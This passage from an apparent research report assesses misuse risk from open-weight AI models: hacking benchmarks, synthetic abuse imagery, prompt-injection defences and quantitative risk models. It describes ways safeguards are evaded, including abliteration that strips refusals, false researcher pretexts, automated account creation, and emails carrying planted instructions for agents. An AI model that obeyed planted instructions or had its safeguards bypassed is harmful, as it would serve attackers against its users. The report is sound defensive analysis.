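AISI reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI still completed the testing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.

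The pattern makes more sense given that security teams also build exploits, to find out which flaws are serious enough to fix first. A model that refused all such work would be of little use to them. Even a well-meaning security company might switch off an opt-in filter for the same reason.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the autumn of 2026

Two stronger open-weight models followed within weeks. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together before that date. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. On average it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web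 pages in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result. The best closed models did so about 20 times.

However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. If its true success rate were one in ten, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers might not get ten attempts, because failed ones can alert the network's defenders. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and its designers made sure there was a way through. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

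Kimi K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion weights. If each took up as much space as in gpt-oss-120b, the file would be about 1,500 gigabytes, and running the model would take roughly 20 graphics cards, each able to run gpt-oss-120b by itself. A hobbyist won't have these at home, but a criminal group could rent them. The security company Irregular ran its own copy and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model of any kind had completed one. Kimi K3 made some progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve finding new flaws in real software, but solved none of them.

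On 14 August, Z.AI announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular later tested the released version, the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Z.AI may have improved protections other than refusals during the delay.

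Some hacking scores may overstate how well a model would do on private software it has never seen. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can make a planted change easy to spot.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability disagree. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The evaluation company Vals found a much smaller difference. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reported in November that DeepSeek was only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted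 group. The gap seems to depend heavily on which tasks and which closed models the testers choose.

Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models in months can also mislead. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model six months behind such a jump may be much further behind in ability than one six months behind in a quieter period. AISI does not assume that open-weight models will repeat the jump on schedule. The gap mostly helps defenders by giving them time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have something similar without safeguards.

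Open-weight models can also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, and which one matters more probably depends on whether the defender is a technology company with its own security engineers or a hospital running old software.

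### Sexual abuse imagery

Most of the evidence on weapons and hacking concerns what people might do with open-weight models, but people have been using these models to make sexual abuse imagery since 2022. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, citing research by the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that finds such material and has it removed) and others.

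The foundation reported in January 2026 that the number of realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse it had discovered rose by 26,362%, or about 264-fold, between 2024 and 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) includes the figure. A percentage this large usually means that the starting number was small, and the foundation can count only the videos it finds, so the figure is better evidence of rapid growth than of the total amount. The videos often showed real, recognisable children, who are victims even though the videos are AI-generated.

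America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These cover grooming guides and apps that undress people in photographs as well as abuse images. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests connected with an international online group devoted to AI-generated abuse material, which had hundreds of members.

Image generators offer a rough comparison between closed and open release. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a closed service in April 2022. The company filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, checked prompts and results, made users register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got the model to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

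Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later with open weights, a licence and the removable filter. The model's training data included a substantial amount of explicit material and some images of child abuse. Kamachee and colleagues judge that its safeguards did not substantially hinder misuse. Within months, online communities were sharing altered versions specialised for explicit images, along with software that people without technical knowledge could use. Offenders could now target people who were not celebrities, because ordinary photographs from social media or a school yearbook were enough.

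The two models differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much effect the filter had. OpenAI had also cleaned its training data and kept the weights private, which stopped people from retraining the model on explicit pictures. Kamachee and colleagues name Stable Diffusion and FLUX as the main models behind realistic explicit deepfakes. This misuse grew even though the developers of both models have supplied filters with at least some versions.

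The researchers found the same pattern in video when they counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video generators appeared in ordinary and explicit online communities. On Reddit, two families accounted for 86% of the search results in the explicit communities but only 40% in the ordinary ones. The pattern was less clear on the largest site for sharing explicit models, where one family accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the ordinary ones, so people there may simply have been using the most popular model for everything. The counts cover all explicit videos, most of which may be legal, because law and ethics prevent researchers from studying abuse material in the same way. This makes the counts a reasonable guide to the models offenders could use, but it is less certain that offenders are using those models.

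Sites that distribute models can remove those designed for abuse, and social media companies can screen uploads. But by the time an image reaches a social media filter, the offender may already have used it to threaten a child.

### Severity, numbers and skill

These crimes require very different amounts of skill and effort. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The table applies these to the three crimes. The entries are rough judgements, particularly for the number of offenders, since nobody has a reliable count.

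| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Synthetic abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possibly mass deaths from one success | From theft to the shutdown of a hospital or power supply | Grave and lasting harm to each victim |
| Number of offenders | Probably very few | Many, from lone criminals to governments | Probably the most, including people with no other criminal history |
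| Skill and resources | Scientific knowledge, materials, a place to work and often months of effort | Some technical skill, though models are taking over more of the work | A computer or an app, and very little skill |
| What the model supplies | Advice, which someone must still carry out by hand | Advice and, increasingly, the attack itself | The finished image |
| Evidence that open-weight models add to the harm | Indirect, from test questions | Strong in simulations | Direct, from images found online |

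Much of the remaining difference between these harms comes from how much of the task the model does. An altered language model can tell someone how to do a laboratory step, but the person still has to obtain the materials and carry out the step, and may fail. An image generator produces the abuse imagery itself. Hacking used to be closer to the laboratory case, but Kimi K3's one complete run through the simulated network suggests that it is moving towards the imagery case.

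A developer testing a model before release should therefore assume a different attacker for each crime. OpenAI's attacker, with a large computing budget and expert knowledge, was a sensible choice for biological weapons, where one well-funded group could do enormous damage. It would be a poor choice for an image generator, where the developer should ask what a teenager with a classmate's photograph could do in an afternoon. Zhang argues that developers should write down these assumptions before testing, because developers often leave them vague, and a reassuring result means little if nobody has said which attacker it covers.

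## Attackers with little skill and attackers who use someone else's service

In OpenAI's worst-case test, the hypothetical attacker had the weights, money and expertise, so an opt-in safeguard would not have stopped them. Many people who want to misuse a model lack these advantages. Some use someone else's app and cannot switch off its safeguards. Others don't know how to run an unprotected model themselves, or won't make the effort.

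### Malicious users of a careful app

Suppose a fraudster opens an account with the homework app and asks it to write a fake letter from a bank. The company's classifier blocks the request. The fraudster intends harm but does not control the classifier, and can only reword the request and try again.

How well this works depends heavily on how many tries the fraudster gets. Suppose the classifier blocks 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent. With 50 attempts, the fraudster has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one letter. A classifier that blocked 95% of attempts would lower this only to 92%. But if the company kept the first classifier and closed each account after three blocked messages, the chance would fall to 27% per account, and the fraudster would need about four accounts on average to succeed once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably do somewhat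 better.

The company can use a published guard classifier for blocking, but it has to build the account limits itself. An app that doesn't require sign-up has no accounts to close.

Attackers on closed services put a lot of effort into getting around such limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes groups, several with links to the Chinese state, that posed as security professionals to get past the safeguards on Google's Gemini models. Some used software that registers new accounts automatically, or pooled accounts from several AI companies so that losing one mattered less. Google disables the accounts it catches. These bans must hinder the attackers, or they would not need such tools, but a well-organised group can evidently keep going despite them. The same obstacles would probably discourage a lone fraudster more.

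### Instructions planted for AI agents

Suppose the homework company turns its tutor into an agent that reads a pupil's email and adds deadlines to a calendar. An outsider could send the pupil an email containing instructions meant for the agent, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. The outsider controls only the text of that email, so the company's safeguards stay on.

Ordinary guard classifiers are poorly suited to this job. They look for harmful content, but whether an instruction to forward a message is harmful depends on whether the pupil or a stranger wrote it. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with 41,824 runs under attack. Classifiers designed for chat did poorly at spotting the planted instructions. More capable models were not necessarily more resistant, and models rarely refused openly. A deployer who installed Llama Guard and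 then moved on to building agents may therefore have much less protection than before.

The cheapest defence is a policy prompt that tells the model to treat documents as information, not as orders. Stronger instructions of this kind were the most effective single defence in *INFUSE*, although their effect on the agent's ordinary work varied between models. They may not help a weak model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test in which an open-weight model with only 1.5 billion weights obeyed planted instructions in 20 of 144 trials without a warning and in 18 of 144 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. A policy prompt works only if the model follows it, so deployers who choose a very small model to save money probably benefit least from it.

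A specialised filter can do better against attacks it recognises, but it may also stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a large open-weight model. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. However, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss few deployers would accept. When the researchers generated new attacks to get around the filter, 8.2% succeeded overall and 13.2% succeeded in the banking tasks.

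A deployer can also limit what the agent can do. The homework company could let its agent add calendar entries but not send email, and enforce the rule in separate code. Planted instructions might still mislead the model, but the code would block any email it tried to send. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a tool that enforces such rules. With no defence, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a workplace chat app, 19% in a banking app and never in an office app, an average of about 26%. With Progent, the average was 4.2%. A second attack, written with Progent in mind, succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

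The researchers caution that the second result comes from a single weak attack on a single weak model. They also point out that attacks tailored to other kinds of defence have raised success rates from near zero to over 90%. Still, unlike better detection, limiting the agent's powers does not depend on recognising the attack.

Users can also reduce the risk by leaving less for the agent to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user had left the action open, and 13.9% when the user had specified it fully. A deployer could have the agent ask "Which bill, and how much?" before it opens any documents.

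### Whether blocked users move to another model

Blocking the fraudster in the homework app prevents less harm if the fraudster then downloads a model with no safeguards. Criminologists call this displacement. Let B be the harm that blocked users would have done in the app, d the share of them who move elsewhere, and q the harm that those who move still manage, as a fraction of what they would have done. If the blocked users are otherwise alike, the harm prevented is:

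B × (1 − d × q)

Suppose an app blocks 100 fraudsters, 60 of them move to an unprotected model, and the new model lets them do half as much harm. Then d is 0.6, q is 0.5, and the block prevents 70% of the harm. The block would prevent nothing if everyone moved and the new model were just as useful. Nobody appears to have measured d or q directly, but there is some evidence about what criminals do when a service blocks them.

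The best evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of online forums where people discuss cybercrime. The researchers collected 97,895 discussions related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. They later examined a smaller sample that ran to July 2026. Early on, forum users swapped messages that got past the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024, they complained that such messages were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

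Some then turned to open-weight models on their own machines, where a trick that works once keeps working because no company can fix it. So d is more than zero. But these models were generally slower and much less useful, and they needed a lot of computing power, which suggests q was well below one. In early 2026, many forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for everyday coding despite its safeguards, and there was no mass move to unprotected models.

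Displacement happens in individual cases. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls. Another user recommended a free tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. NPR does not report whether the person took the advice.

The value of q probably varies widely by crime. A small model on a laptop can write a convincing letter from a bank, so a fraudster loses little by switching. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network loses more, but this loss is shrinking because the open-weight models of autumn 2026 are far better at hacking than the ones forum users complained about in 2024 and 2025.

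### People who could remove a safeguard but may not

Unlike the people discussed so far, someone who downloads a model does not face a safeguard that someone else controls, but may still end up using whatever protections came with it. Two claims mentioned earlier rest on this idea, though neither came with a measurement. The UK AI Security Institute made one about unsophisticated people, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) made the other about users who lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards.

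A lack of skill holds people back only where a protection is already switched on. A lack of incentive may matter more for harm done on impulse. A teenager who asks for a fake nude picture of a classmate might give up after one refusal, even if an hour's searching would turn up another tool. In early 2026, people used the image generator in Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Hughes and colleagues contrast Grok with models that take real effort to misuse. Far more people make such images when any untrained user can do it in seconds. Grok is a closed service, but the same reasoning applies to a downloadable image app with a filter already connected.

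Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. The last column of this table shows what the evidence from earlier sections implies for each tier.

| Tier | What people in it can do | What might still hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run ready-made software and published bypass tools, without changing the weights | Default filters and trained refusals, until they find a way round them or an altered model |
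| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public tools | The size of the largest models |
| Professional teams | Retrain a model fully and build agents around it | Dangerous knowledge that the developer removed from the training data |
| Well-resourced actors | Roughly what the developer's own team can do | Very little that a developer can build into a model |

Opt-in safeguards appear to matter only in the first tier, when someone else has already turned them on. In the second tier, model size is a more serious obstacle. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs many graphics cards to run, and fine-tuning a model usually takes more computing power than running it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models.

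### One altered copy serves everyone

People in one tier can use the work of people in another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

Altering a model has also become easier, so people in the first tier can now do some of what used to require someone in the second. A popular method called abliteration edits a model's weights directly to suppress its tendency to refuse. According to NPR, one free tool does this with two lines of instructions, sometimes in a few minutes. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

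*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most detailed count of altered language models. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (pages that each usually hold one model) from 1,303 accounts, with at least 43.1 million downloads in total. These repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on the site, and one popular unaltered model had 38.4 million downloads by itself. The number of people who downloaded altered models is certainly smaller than the number of downloads, because someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model every time. The search also included the word "roleplay", so it probably picked up some models that people had adjusted mainly for storytelling.

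The most common size was about 8 billion weights, in a file of around 16 gigabytes. A good gaming computer can run a model like that. But Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many hosts. A person who wants an altered model therefore usually has to download it and set it up, which is still a barrier for someone who has only used a chatbot on a phone.

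Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and 5 unmodified ones to test whether the altered models were less cautious. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For requests such as help with designing a scam, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as readily as far larger ones.

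The gap is too large for the test's weaknesses to explain, but the exact figures are unreliable. The test included only five unmodified models, and one of them raised the average considerably by complying with 39% of requests. The other four averaged about 14%. Partial answers counted as compliance. Some requests concerned material that is restricted in China but would alarm few people elsewhere. The test also measured only whether a model complied, so a useless answer about fraud counted as much as a good one.

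In July 2026 the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were altered versions that other people had already published. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Two models is a very small sample, but the result fits Sokhansanj's.

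The test also showed that getting past a model's refusals can take little skill and no changes to the model. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond an ordinary web search. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Each request was a single message, so a persistent user might succeed more often. The test covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation has listed, and results for the rest could differ.

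Sites that distribute models can make altered ones harder to find. Bengio and colleagues regard removing models from sites such as Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though motivated people can still get copies elsewhere. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts supplied 85.8% of the downloads, so removing those accounts would disrupt most of the current supply. But others could upload the same files under new names, and the developer of the abliteration tool told NPR that he is preparing in case sites ban altered models.

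Removing all altered models would also affect people who mean no harm. Security researchers use models without refusals to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. The tool's developer argues that a few large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that under restrictions only the powerful would have unrestricted models. This is a reasonable argument for access to many altered models, but a much weaker one for access to a model trained specifically to help with fraud.

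### Which tools criminals use

Several sources suggest that many criminals still use mainstream AI services or fail to get much out of AI, as we would expect if the skill and incentive needed to remove safeguards hold people back.

- Cisco's security researchers obtained records of what attackers had typed into AI tools on their own machines. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses these records, which come from mainstream products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.
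- Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model, actually relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had got around.
- The security company Rapid7 reports that most criminal AI services in early 2026 repackaged something that already existed, either a commercial service or a fine-tuned open-weight model.

Flashpoint, another security company, saw a different trend in the first half of 2026. It collected more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes, and concluded that individual criminals were increasingly running open-source AI tools on their own machines. If so, more criminals are using AI where no company can block them. But the number of posts is weak evidence of how often this happens, since a post may be an advertisement or idle talk.

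None of these sources can show what share of criminals use unprotected models. Google can monitor Gemini closely, but not an altered model running on someone's laptop. Cisco's analysis covers cloud-based tools, so it would miss local models. Forum posts may leave out profitable methods, because people who find one may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their data leaves out invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

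The popularity of mainstream tools is also weaker evidence for friction than it seems. Most of the AI use that Hughes and colleagues found was for generic work, such as fixing errors in code or writing text for websites. Chatbot safeguards aren't meant to block such requests, so they neither stop these criminals nor give them a reason to switch. Criminals may choose Claude over an altered model simply because Claude writes better code.

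Beginners may also fail for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding even with "Dark AI", chatbots that their sellers advertise as having no restrictions. The beginners did not know enough to correct mistakes in the code the chatbots gave them, and they could already download scripts that worked. This finding is reassuring about unskilled hackers in the period studied, but it will become less reassuring as models make fewer mistakes.

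Better evidence for friction is that tricks for getting past chatbot safeguards soon stop working. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale crime, though they cannot deter motivated attackers. But this evidence comes mainly from services whose owners control the safeguards and keep repairing them. It therefore supports using filters in a careful deployer's app, but is much less relevant to a filter on a criminal's own computer.

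Hughes and colleagues suggest using the prices charged for fake sexual images to measure how hard the images are to make. In 2023 they found a forum user offering to turn a photograph of any woman into a fake nude for $1, or 90 photographs for $75. Customers would be unlikely to pay for images they could easily make themselves, so the price suggests that safeguards or technical difficulty still stood in their way. But these obstacles did little to protect victims, since a customer with no skill needed only a dollar. Researchers could track such prices over time, and a fall after the release of a new image model would suggest that the model had made the images easier to produce.

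## Why protecting most apps does not protect against one attacker

Suppose a developer announces that 90% of the apps built on its model run the recommended guard classifier. That figure is a good guide to how many accidents the classifier prevents, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk that somebody will use the model to start an epidemic. The two calculations below show why. Their numbers are illustrative, as are those in the later worked examples.

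### Accidents add up across apps

An app that gives a child a starvation diet adds one incident to the total, whatever other apps do. If all apps are about equally risky, and deployers prevent the harm that their classifiers flag, the earlier formula H × (1 − r × c) gives the total. In words:

total harm = baseline × (1 − adoption × recall)

If there would be 10,000 incidents a year without safeguards, and the safeguard has 80% recall, 60% adoption leaves 5,200 incidents and 90% adoption leaves 2,800. Each extra percentage point of adoption prevents another 80. A deployer who refuses to install the safeguard leaves its own users exposed but does not undo the protection in other apps, so a campaign for wider adoption can prevent many incidents without reaching every deployer.

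### One success is enough

With a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the main concern is whether anyone succeeds at all. Suppose that n people hold the weights, want to cause a catastrophe and are capable of attempting one. Each has a chance p of succeeding in a given year, and their attempts are independent. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

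For five such holders with a 1% chance each, the chance of a catastrophe is 4.9%. The formula does not include adoption by other deployers, so the chance is still 4.9% if 995 careful deployers run the classifier and the five attackers do not, even though adoption among all 1,000 holders is 99.5%.

The table compares this with two ways of reducing the risk. The last column shows the results if nothing changes for ten years, which matters because a developer cannot recall released weights.

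| Illustrative case | Attackers who try | Chance for each, per year | At least one success in a year | At least one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in safeguard, at any level of adoption by others | 5 | 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Safeguard that attackers cannot remove, which stops 80% of attempts | 5 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Friction that deters three of the five | 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 18.2% |

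Most researchers' estimates of the real risk are lower. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk from attackers working alone or in very small groups. He multiplied the number of people with suitable education and money by the share who could make a virus, the share who could avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. He put the current risk at 0.15% a year. It would rise to about 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The higher figure is very rough, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

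Experts also expect safeguards that attackers cannot switch off to make a large difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if frontier models also had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA companies had to screen customers and orders. An attacker controls none of these measures. DNA sellers do the screening, for instance, so it would apply even to someone running an altered model at home.

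Other people's adoption does not reduce the risk from attackers because no attackers run the safeguard. The first formula would work for attackers too if adoption meant the share of attackers who run it. Five attackers with a 1% chance each would average 0.05 successes a year, which is almost the same as the 4.9% chance given by the "at least one" formula. The "at least one" formula is still useful because it draws attention to how uneven the harm is over time. Righetti's higher estimate amounts to 14,000 expected deaths a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would die in such an epidemic, and in the other year the dead might number in the millions.

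### Hirshleifer's weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction between public goods, which benefit a whole group, including members who did not help provide them. Some depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, and others on the smallest contribution. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall as an example. Every builder's work helps if the wall's strength depends on their combined effort, but if each builder is responsible for one stretch and the enemy can climb over the lowest, the city's safety depends on the laziest builder.

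Varian applied the idea to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people. A larger group makes the system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable when the weakest effort decides the outcome, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who does very little. Protection against accidents in apps resembles the first case, while protection against a catastrophic attack looks more like the second, since each new download may give the weights to somebody who will misuse them.

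The comparison fails in one important respect, because everybody in Hirshleifer's city wants the wall to stand. A builder skimps because the work costs more than it seems worth, and may do better work after seeing that the neighbours have done their part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports an experiment with volunteers. The results matched the theory's prediction that people would leave the work to others least often when the weakest contribution decided the outcome. An attacker wants the wall to fall, so other people's use of a classifier gives the attacker no reason to install one.

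The weakest-link rule also exaggerates the danger from harmless people, because taken literally it implies that one novelist with an unfiltered model leaves the whole world unprotected. A missing safeguard matters for catastrophic misuse only if the person without it wants to cause a catastrophe and has some chance of succeeding.

Hirshleifer's third kind of good, the "best shot", probably fits better from the attackers' side. Only the largest contribution to such a good counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. If five attackers want the same catastrophe, only one of them has to succeed for it to happen, even if the other four fail.

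Varian also considers an attacker who works against the builders. The outcome then depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and the attacker gives up if defence costs little enough relative to what the defender stands to lose. This reasonably describes a fraudster trying to get past the homework app's classifier, but it doesn't describe one with a downloaded model, who faces no classifier.

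### Who leaves the safeguard off

The first formula treats all apps as equally risky, but deployers who skip safeguards may be careless in other ways too. Road safety researchers noticed a similar problem with seat belts. *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* (Evans, 1987) used a finding that drivers who did not wear belts crashed 53% more often than those who did. As belt use spreads, safer drivers tend to start wearing them first, which Evans called "selective recruitment". *Reconsidering the Effects of Seat Belt Laws and Their Enforcement Status* also found strong evidence of this pattern. Among American teenagers, though, belt laws seem to have had more effect on the riskiest drivers.

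Suppose that, before any safeguards, each app without a classifier would cause 53% more incidents than each app with one. With the same 10,000 incidents and 80% recall, 60% adoption would leave about 6,040 incidents instead of 5,200, and 90% would leave about 3,160 instead of 2,800. More incidents remain at both levels, but moving from 60% to 90% adoption now prevents about 2,880 incidents, compared with 2,400 when all apps are equally risky, because the safeguard prevents the most incidents in the apps that adopt last. Evans likewise found that selection could raise or lower the estimated number of lives saved by wider seat belt use, but never by more than 5.3%.

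A few very risky apps would matter far more. If the 10% of apps without a classifier caused half of the baseline harm, 6,000 incidents would remain at 90% adoption. Companion apps that attract lonely teenagers might be among these apps. To know what its safeguards achieve, a developer should therefore look at which apps lack them as well as how many.

Deliberate offenders may avoid protected services almost entirely. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders on certain dark web forums advise each other not to use cloud-based models to make child abuse imagery, and some forums ban people who try. The offenders fear that the companies running those models will keep records and identify them. They have therefore moved to models that nobody else can monitor, and they would not return if more of the services they left adopted safeguards.

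### Attackers who copy each other, improve or switch models

The 4.9% figure assumes, among other simplifications, that attackers act independently. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves, noting that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people inspired by a group but not connected to it carried out half of these. If nine years in ten have three capable attackers and the tenth has 23, the average is still five. The average yearly chance of a success barely changes, at 4.7%, but it is 3% in a quiet year and 21% in the bad one. A few calm years would then be poor evidence that a release was safe.

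Attackers may also depend on the same altered model or the same published method. In the extreme case, all five succeed or all five fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% instead of 4.9%. However, success would then mean five attacks at once, which might overwhelm hospitals that could have coped with one.

The calculation also keeps the attackers' skill and number fixed, although a more capable model could increase both. Righetti points out that someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone expecting three months' work and a 20% chance. If a new model doubled the number of attackers to ten and tripled each one's chance of success to 3%, the risk that at least one succeeds would rise from 4.9% to 26%.

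*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) allows for such changes in nine models of cyberattacks. The researchers estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

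Greater skill does not always raise risk in proportion, because other obstacles remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a possible repeat of a trial that measured how much language models help people with laboratory work. They predicted that if the repeat showed a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

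Friction deters attackers by demanding more effort. Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be bioterrorists give up each time the time required doubles. If he is right, an obstacle would have to make the whole project take two and a half times as long to deter three attackers out of five. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses similar reasoning to convert the strength of an AI assistant's safeguards into a yearly risk, by estimating how many hours novices would lose evading them. A person who runs a downloaded model without its opt-in filter loses no time. The friction row in the table therefore greatly overstates how well a plain opt-in safeguard would deter somebody prepared to spend months in a laboratory, though it might be realistic for other obstacles, such as the need to rent dozens of graphics cards.

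Finally, the calculation assumes that attackers have no other model to use. If they do, a new release adds less risk, but its developer can also achieve less by protecting it. Suppose an older open-weight model already gives each of the five attackers a 0.8% chance. The risk is then 3.9% before the new release, which adds only about one percentage point. Even a perfect built-in safeguard in the new model would leave the risk at 3.9%, because the attackers would go back to the older one. The biology tests of gpt-oss suggest a similar situation. Wallace and colleagues found that their specially trained version was about level with Kimi K2, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on tacit laboratory knowledge, and ahead of all its open-weight rivals on only one of the four main tests.

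### Fraud and abuse imagery

Fraud and abuse imagery fall between everyday accidents and catastrophic attacks. The offenders intend the harm, and those who hold the weights will leave the safeguards off, as a bioterrorist would. But the total harm is the sum of what many offenders do, so stopping one spares that person's victims even if thousands of others carry on. Calculating the chance that at least one offender succeeds would be pointless, since with 10,000 fraudsters it is practically 100%.

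The FBI received over a million complaints of suspected cybercrime in 2025, and fraud accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. These figures cover all online fraud, whether or not it involved AI. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in the same year.

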